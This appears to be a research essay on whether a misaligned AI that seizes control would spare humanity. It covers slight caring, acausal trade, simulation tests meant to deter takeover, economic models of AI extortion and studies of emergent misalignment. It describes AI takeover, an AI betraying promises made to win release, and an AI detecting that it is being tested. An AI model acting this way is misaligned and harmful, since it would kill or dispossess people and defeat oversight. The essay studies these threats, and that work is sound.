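A commenter on Greenblatt's notes called it a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly about humanity would give it a slight share of resources. If preserving Earth loses the AI one galaxy, it loses a hundred billion stars, however many other galaxies it may have. Similarly, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just eats peaches, rather than giving apples 1 percent of the pantry. Even a person who likes some variety may be satisfied with five favourite fruits and never get to the tenth. On this view, a small motivation affects what the AI does only if the AI has some extra feature, such as a strong drive for variety or steeply diminishing returns on everything else it wants.

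Another commenter expressed the sacrifice in units of computation. The commenter thought that most AIs would choose a universe with humans over an otherwise identical one without them, but that this preference doesn't show how much they would give up for it. Advanced computers might perform at least 10³⁵ operations per second for each kilogram of matter. If an 80-kilogram person needs a hundred times that weight to live on, then one second of that person's life displaces roughly 10³⁹ operations, or about 3 billion years of work for all the computers in the world at the time of writing. That amount is huge in absolute terms, which Greenblatt doesn't dispute, but the same allowance for eight billion people comes to only about three parts in 10¹⁷ of the Sun's mass.

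Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means caring enough to allocate between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. He would call the attitude to apples a slight preference. An agent that slightly cares would still allocate a billionth of its resources after learning that it is far richer than it had thought. An agent with a slight preference would give up a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share of its resources as it gets richer. Greenblatt expects AIs to care in the first way, though he agrees that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep the humans who happened to be using some of that matter when it arrived. People often care about more than the final arrangement. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

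The critic agreed that this describes humans and any mind that works like a parliament of smaller agents, but thought it was a poor description of AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for good results. Another commenter found it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share human scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about a small amount of something as about a vast amount. The commenter argued that a mind that generalised this tendency would lose many of its abilities. Greenblatt replied that advanced minds might well have preferences that weren't linear, or weren't only about how matter ends up, and that such preferences could still be very inhuman.

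The argument about lost abilities seems weak, because an agent can count galaxies and still want the billionth less than the second. Reinforcement learning is a better reason to expect linear returns, since developers might reward an AI in proportion to how much it gets done. But no training task involves resources on the scale of a galaxy, so training would not determine how the AI valued resources on that scale.

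Another commenter described two other ways an AI might care about humans and still let them die. It might try to give each of its concerns a small share of resources, but have so many concerns that the share for humans was worth less than the galaxies it would lose by slowing down. Or it might decide the best use of each block of resources in turn, considering humans every time but never choosing them. The commenter saw no reason to think Greenblatt's picture noticeably more likely than these. On that basis, the commenter put the chance of AIs sparing people out of niceness at no more than about 25 percent, and privately much lower.

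### How much an AI would have to care

Much of this dispute comes down to a single inequality. Let R be all the resources that the AI can reach, and c the share it gives up by sparing humanity. Let V(x) be the value it gets from spending an amount x on its other projects, and let w be the weight it puts on humans being alive, measured in the same units. If it weighs one thing against the other, it spares humanity only if

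w > V(R) − V((1 − c)R).

The right-hand side is the value the AI loses. In the examples below, c is one billionth and R is 4 × 10²⁰ stars.

With linear returns, V(x) = x, and the loss is cR, or 4 × 10¹¹ stars. A preference for human survival worth one star system is too weak by a factor of 400 billion, or 4 trillion in a universe ten times larger. Keeping people only as uploads would take a trillionth of the total, which is still 400 million stars. This is the peach-eater's case, and his conclusion is correct for an AI with linear returns.

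With logarithmic returns, V(x) = ln x, so the AI values every doubling of its resources equally. The loss is then −ln(1 − c), which is almost exactly one billionth. This does not depend on R, so the weight needed is the same however large the universe is. Since a doubling is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, the AI spares humanity if it values human survival at more than about one 700-millionth of a doubling.

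These two AIs could behave identically while they controlled few resources. Suppose that each, when it controlled two star systems, would have given up at most one to keep humanity alive. For the linear AI, w is then one star, and it kills everyone once it can reach the galaxies. For the logarithmic AI, w is 0.69, about 700 million times what it needs to be for the AI to spare humanity. Anyone who had watched both AIs make decisions about a star or two could not have told which would spare humanity later.

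Diminishing returns are not always enough to save biological humans. If V(x) is the square root of x, the AI would lose about 10 by keeping them, while the same willingness to give up one star of two implies a weight of only about 0.41. That weight is too small by a factor of about 24, so the AI doesn't keep biological humans. It does keep uploads, because giving up a trillionth loses it only 0.01. So the critic was right that returns must diminish steeply enough, and the form in which people survived would be a clue to how steeply they did.

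An AI with satiable goals wants a limited amount of what it values and gains nothing from more. If all but a billionth of the universe is enough to satisfy it, it loses nothing by leaving the rest to humanity, so any positive weight on human survival is enough. In practice the weight might have to be slightly larger, because the AI could use spare resources to improve its chances of getting what it wants, and living humans might interfere. But if the AI accepted Christiano's one-in-a-billion limit on that risk, it would need to care only about a billionth as much about human survival as about its own goals.

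Greenblatt says he isn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. But an agent that always gives a fixed share to each of its concerns acts as though it had logarithmic returns on each of them. An agent with logarithmic returns and weights a₁, a₂ and so on does best by giving the first concern a share of a₁ / (a₁ + a₂ + ...), and likewise for the others. With weights of $5 and 5 cents, apples would get about 1 percent of the fruit budget, which the critic says he would never give them. By the same formula, an AI with too many concerns could let humans die. If it had ten billion concerns of equal weight, each would get a ten-billionth. That is a tenth of what sparing humanity might take, so humans would die even though the AI cared about them as much as about anything else.

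The inequality doesn't apply to an AI that follows a strict rule. If the AI won't consider plans that kill everyone, it never compares people with galaxies, so the number of galaxies makes no difference. Such a rule is closest to the restraint in the comment on boundaries. In another forum discussion, a participant defined a pure-consequentialist AI as one that acts on preferences about the state of the universe in the distant future, and disagreed with people who expect capable AIs to be purely consequentialist. The participant thought an AI could be consequentialist enough to invent technology and improve itself without being a pure consequentialist.

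### What survivors could learn about the AI's goals

If survivors had ruled out outside compensation and usefulness, and were sure that the AI spared them because it cared, they could learn something about the structure of its goals even without knowing what its other goals were. An AI with linear returns in everything would have had to value human survival more than 400 billion stars, or 50 stars for each of the eight billion people alive. This is possible, but an AI that valued people in general that highly would have little reason to stop at eight billion. One star can support a great many people, so the AI would do best by using all the stars to make more people.

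If an AI spares humanity but uses the stars for something else, its care must be limited in some way. Perhaps it cares only about people who already exist, or is satisfied once humanity is safe, or gives humanity a fixed share, or follows a rule. A commenter under Nesov's essay argued that a future in which humanity keeps a small allotment depends on a very fragile balance, because AIs that valued humans a little less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them a little more would share real power. That is true of an AI with linear returns in both its own projects and the number or size of human communities, because it would give all its resources to one or the other. It is much less true of an AI that cares only about existing people. Their number and needs are limited, so one would expect the AI to give them a small allotment across a wide range of weights it might place on them.

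Another clue for survivors would be whether they were the original people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that horses are still around because some humans enjoy having them. He says that an AI with a similar liking for humans would spare them only if it enjoyed them more than all the puppets it could make from their bodies. In the comments, he adds that such an AI, like conservationists improving on nature, could end up with a facsimile of humanity. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes wondered whether an easily made fake would be enough, as a plush toy can be for a child who wants a pet. An AI that merely liked having humans around would have reason to improve or replace them. If it kept the original people, unaltered and in their own bodies, it was more probably respecting beings who already existed.

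Whether the AI had also spared other animals would be informative. Respect for the boundaries of all moral patients would extend to chimpanzees and whales, whereas a preference about humans that the AI had picked up in training might not. One of Greenblatt's readers pointed out that an AI which gave other species any consideration would have to give up far more, because there are so many animals and their ecosystems are so hard to untangle. A living ocean would therefore suggest that the AI's restraint was general, and that it was either strong or didn't depend on how much the AI had to give up. People living in shelters on a dead planet would suggest that the restraint was narrower or weaker.

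The number of people killed during the takeover would also be evidence about the AI's motive. John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt in 2026, doubts that industrial expansion would kill billions incidentally and leave the rest alive, because the AI would need a "Goldilocks-level" preference for keeping humans alive, strong enough that it chose a slower and less deadly way of taking power but too weak for it to care about billions of deaths as collateral damage. Levin was writing only about how many people would die. But if he is right that such preferences are rare, people who survived a takeover with few deaths would have some reason to think that the AI had a strong preference or a firm rule, since very faint concern would more often have been accompanied by mass killing. If the AI instead killed most of humanity to secure its position and then carefully preserved the remainder, it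 could hardly have had a strict rule against killing. It might still have had share-based care, which Greenblatt expects to prevent incidental deaths from industry much more reliably than deliberate killing during a takeover.

The longer an AI spared humanity, the more evidence there would be about its values. The critic who wrote about peaches also described a toy model of an AI that sometimes chooses options it doesn't like best, but chooses them less often the less it likes them. Asked once what to do with Earth, this AI might choose to preserve it, but in a long plan it could choose differently at every step. If, to use invented numbers, it picks preservation one time in ten and must pick it at five steps in a row, it will complete the plan only one time in 100,000. So an AI's kind answers to quick questions would be poor evidence of what it would do over centuries. But if people were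 still alive after the AI had had thousands of chances to abandon them, something steadier, such as a rule or a settled division of resources, would explain their survival much better than a faint inclination.

Greenblatt mentions a related weakness in slight care, which is that people and organisations are very bad at acting on extremely small priorities unconnected with the rest of what they do, even when acting on them would take little effort or money. He thinks it unlikely, though plausible, that AIs would slightly want to keep humans alive but never get around to it. To the extent that this happens, the AIs that leave survivors would include fewer that care only very slightly about humans, but it would not rule out AIs that care strongly about humans and about nothing else that humans value.

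### What would happen to the remaining resources

If the AI follows a rule about existing beings, the rule would still apply outside the solar system. It would presumably cover aliens, so the AI might spare an inhabited planet that a less restrained AI would take apart. It might also cover minds that the AI makes for its own purposes, since they exist once it has made them. An AI that refused to mistreat any existing mind would be less likely to put the galaxies to some of their worst uses, such as factories full of suffering workers. But the rule would give it no reason to make happy minds or anything beautiful, and what it did in places where it met nobody would depend entirely on its other goals.

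An AI with logarithmic returns on many separate concerns would divide the galaxies among them. For anyone who thinks the AI picked up a little of what humans value, this is more hopeful than linear returns. Under linear returns, a weak liking for friendship or music would get nothing if the AI had any stronger use for the same matter. Under logarithmic returns, it would get a share in proportion to its weight, but so would every other weak preference. Greenblatt's critic made this point about Earth. If small motivations matter, the AI might act on a small wish to remake the planet so as to maximise law-abiding behaviour, or to create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant, even if that killed everyone. Greenblatt replied that keeping humans alive would take few resources even for an AI that destroyed the Earth for some such purpose. His reply concerns human survival, but in other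 galaxies the AI could act on its odd preferences, including a slight taste for cruelty if it had one, without having to accommodate humans.

Satiable goals could leave the most for humans to use, whatever the goals were about. An AI that wanted one perfect copy of some crystal, and had no use for more than a few stars, might let the survivors have a galaxy if they asked. Its only reason to refuse would be any risk it saw in letting them grow powerful. But such an AI would also have little reason to expand, except perhaps to send out probes as a precaution against rivals. If it is converting thousands of galaxies to its own uses, survivors should doubt that all its goals are satiable.

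Most AIs with complicated values would probably have several kinds of goals, and the easily satisfied ones would not determine what happens to the galaxies. An AI might want humanity to be safe, want to finish a large but limited scientific project, and want to make as many copies of some pattern as it can. Once it had met the first two goals, it would gain nothing by putting more resources into them, so it could put everything left over into the copies, even if it cared far more about human safety than about a million copies. Its treatment of people would be excellent evidence that it cared about them but almost no evidence about the pattern, whose copies would take up nearly the whole universe.

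## The view that sparing is bought or convenient

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive because they were useful to it, as a farmer keeps hens. It might also spare them because someone else wanted them alive and would give it something in return, as a kidnapper feeds a hostage for ransom.

Christiano thinks reasons such as trade matter more than kindness, to the extent that the two can be separated, but he deliberately left trade out of his argument that an AI might be slightly kind. He compares an AI that spares people as part of a trade to the alien ants in Soares's parable, supposing the ants held back only because humans had some power.

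### Selling humans to aliens

In the simplest kind of trade, which requires no unusual theory, the AI expands until it meets another civilization, some of whose members want humans to exist and offer it matter arranged the way it wants in exchange for people. Soares allows for this in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, a post that otherwise argues against such hopes. He thinks an AI that killed everyone might first scan and store their brains in case it could trade them later, and that friendly aliens might then give the people they received a small region to live in.

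The prospect of a sale explains stored scans much better than it explains living people. Scans of everyone might weigh 130 grams, and the AI might have to wait a long time for a customer. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (David Matolcsi, 2024) estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common they would already have conquered Earth. Even if both sides expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would not meet for 50 million years. One of Soares's readers suggested that aliens might care about physical continuity and so pay for people who had never stopped living, but the AI would have to guess that in advance. The same reader also worried that aliens with frightening tastes might pay for something much worse.

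The AI would have no prospect of selling humans to aliens if none were within reach, if they were indifferent to humans, or if they had nothing it wanted. If it did spare people in order to sell them, survivors could infer that it expected to meet aliens and had a use for what they could give. Both an AI that wanted paperclips and an AI that loved music could have this reason to spare people.

### Trading with a humanity that kept control

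In acausal trade, the AI would spare humanity in exchange for something from a partner it never has contact with. The partner people discuss most is humanity in another version of history, where it kept control of its AIs. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, such histories are as real as this one. The partner could also be a civilization too far away for its signals ever to reach the AI.

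Much of Soares's post argues against the idea that clever agents cooperate out of fellow feeling. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Soares's paperclip-making AI cooperates with a player whose choice depends on its own, because it gets more paperclips that way. It betrays a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's behaviour doesn't depend on the AI's choice. People who build an AI without being able to tell whether it will return the favour are like the rock. Any reward for returning it has to come from someone who can tell whether the AI will do so, and who has something to give.

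Suppose there are ten equally likely histories. In one of them humans keep control, and in nine an AI takes over. Each history contains 4 billion reachable galaxies, and sparing humanity loses an AI four of them. The trade then goes as follows:

1. The winning humans adopt a policy. For each losing history in which the AI spares people, they will turn five of their own galaxies into whatever that AI wants.
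2. They study how such AIs arise, perhaps by simulating many of them, and predict which would spare people.
3. Each AI, which can't observe the winners, works out that they probably have this policy. It can kill everyone and have four more galaxies at home, or spare them and have five elsewhere.
4. If it values paperclips in other histories as much as its own, it spares people, for a profit of one galaxy.
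5. The winners give up 45 galaxies, about one part in 90 million of what they have, and people live in nine histories where they would have died.

More generally, if a share p of histories are winners and sparing takes a share c of an AI's resources, the winners must give up at least c(1 − p)/p of their own. If c is one billionth, this minimum is nine billionths when one history in ten is a winner, 0.1% when one in a million is, and practically everything when one in a billion is.

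The trade would fail with an AI that cared only about its own history, or that ignored what it couldn't cause. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* warns against assuming that AIs will reason in the required way. Even if acausal trade is right by a decision theory's own standard of expected value, agents who follow that theory won't necessarily end up with more resources. In a comment under that post, Anthony DiGiovanni adds that where such behaviour loses an agent resources and doesn't change anyone's prediction, selection would probably work against it.

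### Mercy in case the world is a test

A less sophisticated AI might spare humanity out of fear that it was in a simulation. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and Matolcsi turned it into a detailed proposal.

He suggests that humans who succeed in building an aligned superintelligence should use a small part of their resources to simulate civilizations on the verge of building powerful AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over its world. If software can't achieve this, they could use real planets with fake stars in the sky. To pass the test, a simulated AI that takes over must stop anyone from building other dangerous AIs, leave the humans otherwise unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever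 enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that passes gets ten real planets, while one that fails gets at most a server to run on.

An AI in the real world can't be sure that it isn't taking this test. Let q be the probability it assigns to being in the test. If it spares people, it gains ten planets with probability q and loses one with probability 1 − q, so it comes out ahead on average if 10q > 1 − q, or q > 1/11. If the AI minds the delay more than the loss of one planet, ten planets are far too few. Matolcsi would increase the reward to make up for the delay, and thinks enough people care about their friends and families that a fraction of a ten-millionth of humanity's resources would go to such rewards.

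Soares asked why simulators would reward mercy in particular, when they might equally reward an AI for being good at achieving its own goals or for filling the universe with corkscrews. He also expects an AI to recognise when it is in reality, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation and because some things, such as a real stock market's reaction to a superintelligence's trades, may be very hard to fake. Matolcsi replies that this second argument only defeats simulations run by people with today's technology. On the question of reward, he argues that an AI wondering who would bother to simulate Earth at exactly this moment would naturally think of humanity's descendants.

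One commenter pointed out that an AI that had taken over the universe could run simulations of its own, in which young AIs that ignored humans came to no harm. Matolcsi thought humans would be hard to outbid, because the reward takes more resources than the simulations, and some humans would give far more than one planet to save an Earth. But he agreed that an ideal reasoner would care only about the total reward offered, not the number of simulations. He kept the simulations in his proposal because the first AI to take over may not be an ideal reasoner, and might respond to the possibility of being tested even if it wouldn't respond to acausal trade.

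The winners might not keep their promise. A second commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought that a child who had vowed to spend only a hundred-millionth of his fortune that way would usually keep his word. He made his own promise publicly because he worried that after a million safe years he would no longer feel like giving up ten planets in return for one.

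Under this proposal, once the AI has rewritten itself, it may do as it likes with everything beyond Earth, so being spared would give survivors almost no evidence of what it would do there. They could learn more from how long they survived. An AI that was merely being careful would stop sparing people once it felt sure its world was real. If people were still alive long after that, the AI had probably bound itself early or had some other reason to spare them.

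### Whether the winners could afford it

Soares's main objection to payment by other branches of history is that humanity may keep control in hardly any of them. Someone can give humanity a 20 percent chance of keeping control without believing that it does so in 20 percent of the branches that start from today, because the outcome may already be practically settled even though we don't know what it is. Similarly, he argues, there is more than a one in a billion chance that physicists are wrong about the speed of light being a limit, but that doesn't mean one photon in every billion exceeds it.

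If victory needed 75 independent quantum coincidences, each with a 50% chance, the winning branches would have 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total weight, or about one part in 4 × 10²². Soares says the winners would struggle to buy a single star for the losers even if they spent everything. If 4 × 10²⁰ stars are reachable, the winners could buy about a hundredth of a star per losing branch.

Matolcsi found a number as small as 2⁻⁷⁵ hard to believe, since a war over Taiwan or one well-timed conversation might change the outcome. Another participant argued that if Soares's work lowers the risk of takeover by even one part in ten billion, a bit or two of randomness can shift the outcome by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵, because his birth depended on a little quantum randomness some decades earlier. Soares then explained that he had meant the number as the point at which the winners can no longer buy a star, not as an estimate.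 He thought it very likely that 75 coincidences would be enough starting from 50 years ago, but guessed that they would not be enough starting from now, and said he hadn't thought about it in detail.

People in branches that split off recently have the strongest reason to rescue us, since we are their other selves, but few of those branches may be winners. There may be many more winners among branches that split off long ago, but these have vastly more lost worlds to choose from and less reason to care about ours. Soares also expects rival bids, for instance from other branches where an AI wants staples.

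Still, the numbers that rule out trading for half the universe don't obviously rule out trading for Earth. If humanity won in only one branch in ten billion, the people there could offer at most 0.4 of a galaxy for each losing branch. By Ord's figure for how fast galaxies become unreachable, that would make up for about six months of delay, but it would take everything the winners had. If humanity won in one branch in a hundred million, the winners could make up for the same delay with a hundredth of their resources. Some of Soares's critics accept his arguments about large shares of the universe and reject them only for tiny ones, which seems the right distinction.

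### Cooperating by example

An AI that practices evidential cooperation in large worlds supposes that the universe is large enough to contain many agents who think much as it does. Its decision to give up a little to help others is evidence that those agents, facing similar choices, will do the same, and some of them will be able to further its goals. It therefore acts as it would like them all to act, without needing policies or predictions about particular partners. A person who votes because people like her will probably also vote is reasoning in roughly the same way.

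For humans to benefit, some of the agents whose cooperation the AI wants must care about beings such as humans. The AI must also think its decision is evidence about theirs, which it may not if it concludes that hardly anyone reasons as it does. Finally, keeping humans alive must be a good way to help those agents, compared with the other things they would like the AI to do.

Survivors could infer more from this motive than from a single sale about what the AI would do with the galaxies. If the AI followed the reasoning through, it would have no reason to stop at Earth. It would give some weight to its fellow cooperators' values in everything it did, and would do for them whatever its position allowed it to do most easily. Some of those values might be humanlike, but the AI would be weighing the values of the whole group, most of which nobody on Earth could guess.

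### Useful people and expensive wars

Some reasons for sparing people depend only on the AI's circumstances. Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. Barnett expects an AI whose goals differed from ours to prefer a negotiated settlement to war, because war is destructive and a settlement can leave both sides better off. A critic accepted that reasoning but argued that the AI would never concede more than it would lose by exterminating humanity, and that this loss may be much less than people need to live on. The loss would also keep shrinking as the AI spread its hardware beyond the reach of anything people could destroy.

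Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful. He models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc to make them, but humans own the zinc. It can trade for the zinc or steal it, and Thompson works out which it will do as the humans' position gets worse.

While a government can still punish the AI, the AI trades, provided that people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. Otherwise the threat of punishment isn't credible, and the AI steals. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move their production to a rival's territory, so the AI takes only part of their zinc to keep them from leaving. If there are no rivals, the AI taxes people instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything have no incentive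 to produce as much again.

Taking a moderate amount beats stealing everything, in both of these cases, if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Here S is what the AI gets by stealing everything once, s is what it gets in each period after that, and T is what it gets in every period by taking a moderate amount. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value it puts now on a unit of zinc in the next period. If S is 100, s is 20 and T is 50, δ must be at least 50/80, or 0.625. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough.

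In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People then make just enough zinc for themselves, so that there is no surplus to steal, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. It will pay if trade, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as ignoring people. If trade is worth 50 and ignoring them is worth 40, the discount factor must be at least 0.8. Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI and have nowhere to go, and that the AI is impatient.

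The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that the AI has a use for what humans make. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that an AI that is better than people at everything may still gain by leaving dull work to them and saving its own effort for harder things. But comparative advantage only makes it worthwhile to trade with people who will be there anyway, not to feed them and leave them the land. Suppose that after stealing everything the AI could put machines on the same land and get 200 units in each later period, instead of 20. Then s exceeds both S and T, the left side of the inequality is negative, and the AI won't spare humans however patient it is. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them with its pollution, and suggests that they could bribe it to pollute less, but they would still need something that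 it wanted.

If an AI spared people because they were useful, they could probably tell, because it would have work for them. Thompson remarks that the same logic covers slavery, under which a patient owner provides food, healthcare and education so far as these raise output. Such an AI would want resources, as nearly any ambitious AI would, whatever it planned to use them for. Usefulness also becomes a weaker explanation over time. A planet's zinc might matter to an AI in its first decade, but hardly to one with a billion galaxies, so people still alive and idle by then could practically rule out usefulness as the reason.

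### Keeping a bargain

Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes power gained through honoured deals, but a takeover could still involve a smaller bargain. People might let an AI out of confinement, or stop fighting it, in return for its promise to leave them alone.

Soares thinks such promises are worthless unless people's decision to release the AI depends on whether this particular AI would keep its word. If they can't read its mind, an AI that plans to betray them can make every argument an honest one can, and it gets released just the same. If they could read its mind well enough to know, he thinks they could probably build an AI that wanted good things in the first place. Barnett's critic adds that betrayal would get easier every year as the AI grew stronger, unless people kept a way to punish it, such as a device that destroyed valuable resources if they died.

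If an AI kept a promise to spare humanity after everyone had lost the power to punish it, it might value keeping its word, in which case it would probably keep other promises too. Or it might want a good reputation with parties it had yet to meet. Neither motive would affect what it did with the galaxies unless it had promised somebody something about them.

The AI might also have changed its own goals. An AI that wanted only paperclips could find that nobody believed its promises, and calculate that it would get more paperclips by really giving human wishes as much weight as paperclips. Its motive would be purely selfish, but after the change it would care about people, and that care would guide its large projects. It would devote half the galaxies to each goal if both had logarithmic returns, or all of them to whichever goal each galaxy would advance more if returns were linear.

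### What the buyers would want

Raemon, replying to Greenblatt's notes, objected that buyers might prefer stored copies or a zoo over people living freely. The objection is strong against sales to aliens, since scans are easy to store and aliens may have their own ideas about what makes a human worth having. Soares similarly warned that buyers who weren't acting purely out of kindness might twist people into creatures they liked better.

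Greenblatt's case for outside compensation works even if most potential buyers don't want people left free, or don't want people at all. He thinks it plausible that almost all other parties have better uses for their resources, but so little is needed that a tiny fraction of them, each spending a non-trivial share, could be enough. This is reasonable, but the AI would have to expect offers for leaving people free in particular, and those offers would have to exceed any from buyers who wanted something else done with the same people.

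Matolcsi, one would-be buyer, has published what he would give an AI for sparing humanity. He would give ten planets if it left people alive and free on Earth, less a deduction in proportion to how many it had killed. He would give two if it preserved only some free population, or killed everyone physically but ran their uploads, provided the uploads were conscious in the way people are. He would add ten for improvements to Earth that the inhabitants didn't mind. If buyers generally felt as he does, an AI would have good reason to keep living people and not just scans, so the form in which humanity survived would be a clue to who the buyers were.

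### What a purchase would say about the galaxies

If a misaligned AI spared humanity to sell people to passing aliens or under an arrangement to mine zinc, its decision would reveal almost nothing about the rest of the universe, because the AI wouldn't need to like people to make the deal. The decision would reveal more if the AI spared them as part of an acausal trade.

An AI that spared people for the sake of parties it could never meet would show that it cares about what happens far away and acts on predictions of what others would do there. It would presumably make other trades like this. It would also have concluded that powerful parties who value humans exist, or probably exist, and a superintelligence's conclusion would be strong evidence that they do. Those parties are presumably doing worthwhile things with the regions they control, which would be good news about the universe as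 a whole, though not about the part the AI had taken. Soares stresses this difference, arguing that a humanity that survives this way has destroyed nearly everything of value within its own reach and is living on the charity of others.

The buyers' moral standards could be evidence about the AI's goals. Matolcsi wouldn't give ten planets to an AI that would use them for an atrocity, though he would look for another payment acceptable to both sides. If most buyers had similar standards, AIs with monstrous goals would find it harder to get paid, so people whose survival had been bought could think it somewhat less likely that their AI had such goals.

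The same trades might influence some of what the AI does elsewhere. The commenter who thought a misaligned AI might directly secure only a millionth of the attainable value added that acausal trade might recover some more, "e.g. 10%". That would be 100,000 times as much, but the commenter gave no argument for it. Another commenter imagined superintelligences in different histories agreeing to optimise the universe jointly. Under such an agreement, if humanity had a 1 percent chance of aligning its AI, even a misaligned AI might give human values a weight of 1 percent, and aligned AIs would give up 99 percent of their universe in exchange.

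Anyone with linear returns gains nothing from this exchange, because one percent of every universe is the same amount as all of one universe in a hundred. Soares asked why the winners would fill half their universe with paperclips in return for half a universe of fun elsewhere, when they could have the fun at home. They gain only if they prefer a little in many universes to a lot in one, or if the AI can supply something they can't make themselves.

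Living people are such a thing, because the winners can fill their own galaxies with happy minds without paying anybody, but they can save the people of a lost Earth only by paying the AI that holds them. Even Matolcsi says that a total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible wherever it is, should think his proposal a bad deal. He makes it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. So buyers might well pay only for Earth, and evidence that they had done so would only slightly support the hope for 10 percent.

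Prevention may be a better prospect. If an AI meant to fill the universe with something horrible, even total utilitarians would have a reason to offer it something in exchange for not doing so, and Matolcsi suggests offering quite a lot. He also suggests a much larger bargain with an AI that wants only to survive or to finish some limited task. In simulations, such an AI would be guaranteed what it wanted if it built a successor aligned with humanity and handed over power, but would have only an even chance of getting it if it merely left people alone. If that worked, humanity would get nearly everything from an AI that had never cared about it. Survivors left with only Earth would know that their AI had not accepted such an offer, and could suspect that it wanted more than survival or a limited task.

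Greenblatt lists trade and the AI's own care as separate reasons why it might keep people alive, but they are probably not independent. Both depend on how often powerful minds care a little about the weak. The more often they do, the more buyers there are for human survival, and the more likely it is that the AI that took over Earth has some kindness of its own. So if people discovered that someone had paid for their lives, they would have less need to explain their survival by the AI's kindness, but they would also have learned that kindness was more common among powerful minds than they might have feared.

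## Whether an AI's values come as a bundle

If survivors ruled out that their AI had spared them in exchange for something or because they were useful, they could conclude that it cared about people at least slightly. What they could infer about its other values depends on whether AIs acquire values separately or together. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of all AIs end up caring about humans and a fifth end up valuing friendship for its own sake. If AIs acquire these values separately, a fifth of those that care about humans will value friendship, the same share as among all AIs, so caring about humans is no evidence of valuing friendship. If AIs almost always acquire both values or neither, nearly every AI that cares about humans will value friendship too. The common-cause argument works only if values come bundled like this. An AI that has restraint but nothing else humans value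 is much more likely if values come separately.

Researchers can test this by training a language model to have one trait and then checking what else changed. So far they have mostly tested bad traits.

### How one bad habit spreads

Betley and colleagues published the best-known result in 2025. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't warn about them. Yet when users asked about other subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

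In a variant of the experiment, users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The code was still insecure, but Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment. Apparently the model had generalised from the ill will implied by giving users insecure code they hadn't asked for, rather than from the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each field. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the correct answers didn't. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. Because a reward carries far less information than a written example, they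 suggest that the model already had some representation of general badness and training only strengthened it. These experiments are fairly strong evidence that an AI's vices come as a bundle.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to express harmless but eccentric tastes in art, music and literature, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. This model also became somewhat misaligned in general, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. The result is unusually relevant to people spared by a misaligned AI, because it connects an aesthetic preference with attitudes to people. But it supports the bundle view only modestly, because Tan and colleagues think the model interpreted the odd answers as malicious, and it may have taken them for trolling.

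Part of the effect may come from catastrophic forgetting rather than generalisation. In catastrophic forgetting, new training overwrites what a model learned before, including its safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment, but the most up-voted ones caused some too. Forgetting is a likelier explanation for this than generalisation, because good chemistry answers are unlikely to teach ill will. Forgetting would still make good traits disappear together, but only because developers had added them together in a short final stage of training.

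### Characters in the training data

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features, to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was active mainly on text in which morally dubious characters speak. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models mostly removed the misalignment. Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

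One explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character while learning to predict human text. When developers then train it on bad advice, strengthening a character who would give such advice is an easy way to fit the examples. But that character also does other bad things, and the model starts doing them too.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four openly available models. By strengthening a single persona feature, they could make an aligned model misaligned in up to 62 percent of its answers, and they could return misaligned models almost to normal in the same way. To trace these features to their sources, they searched a million web documents for related text and found many stories about villains and domination.

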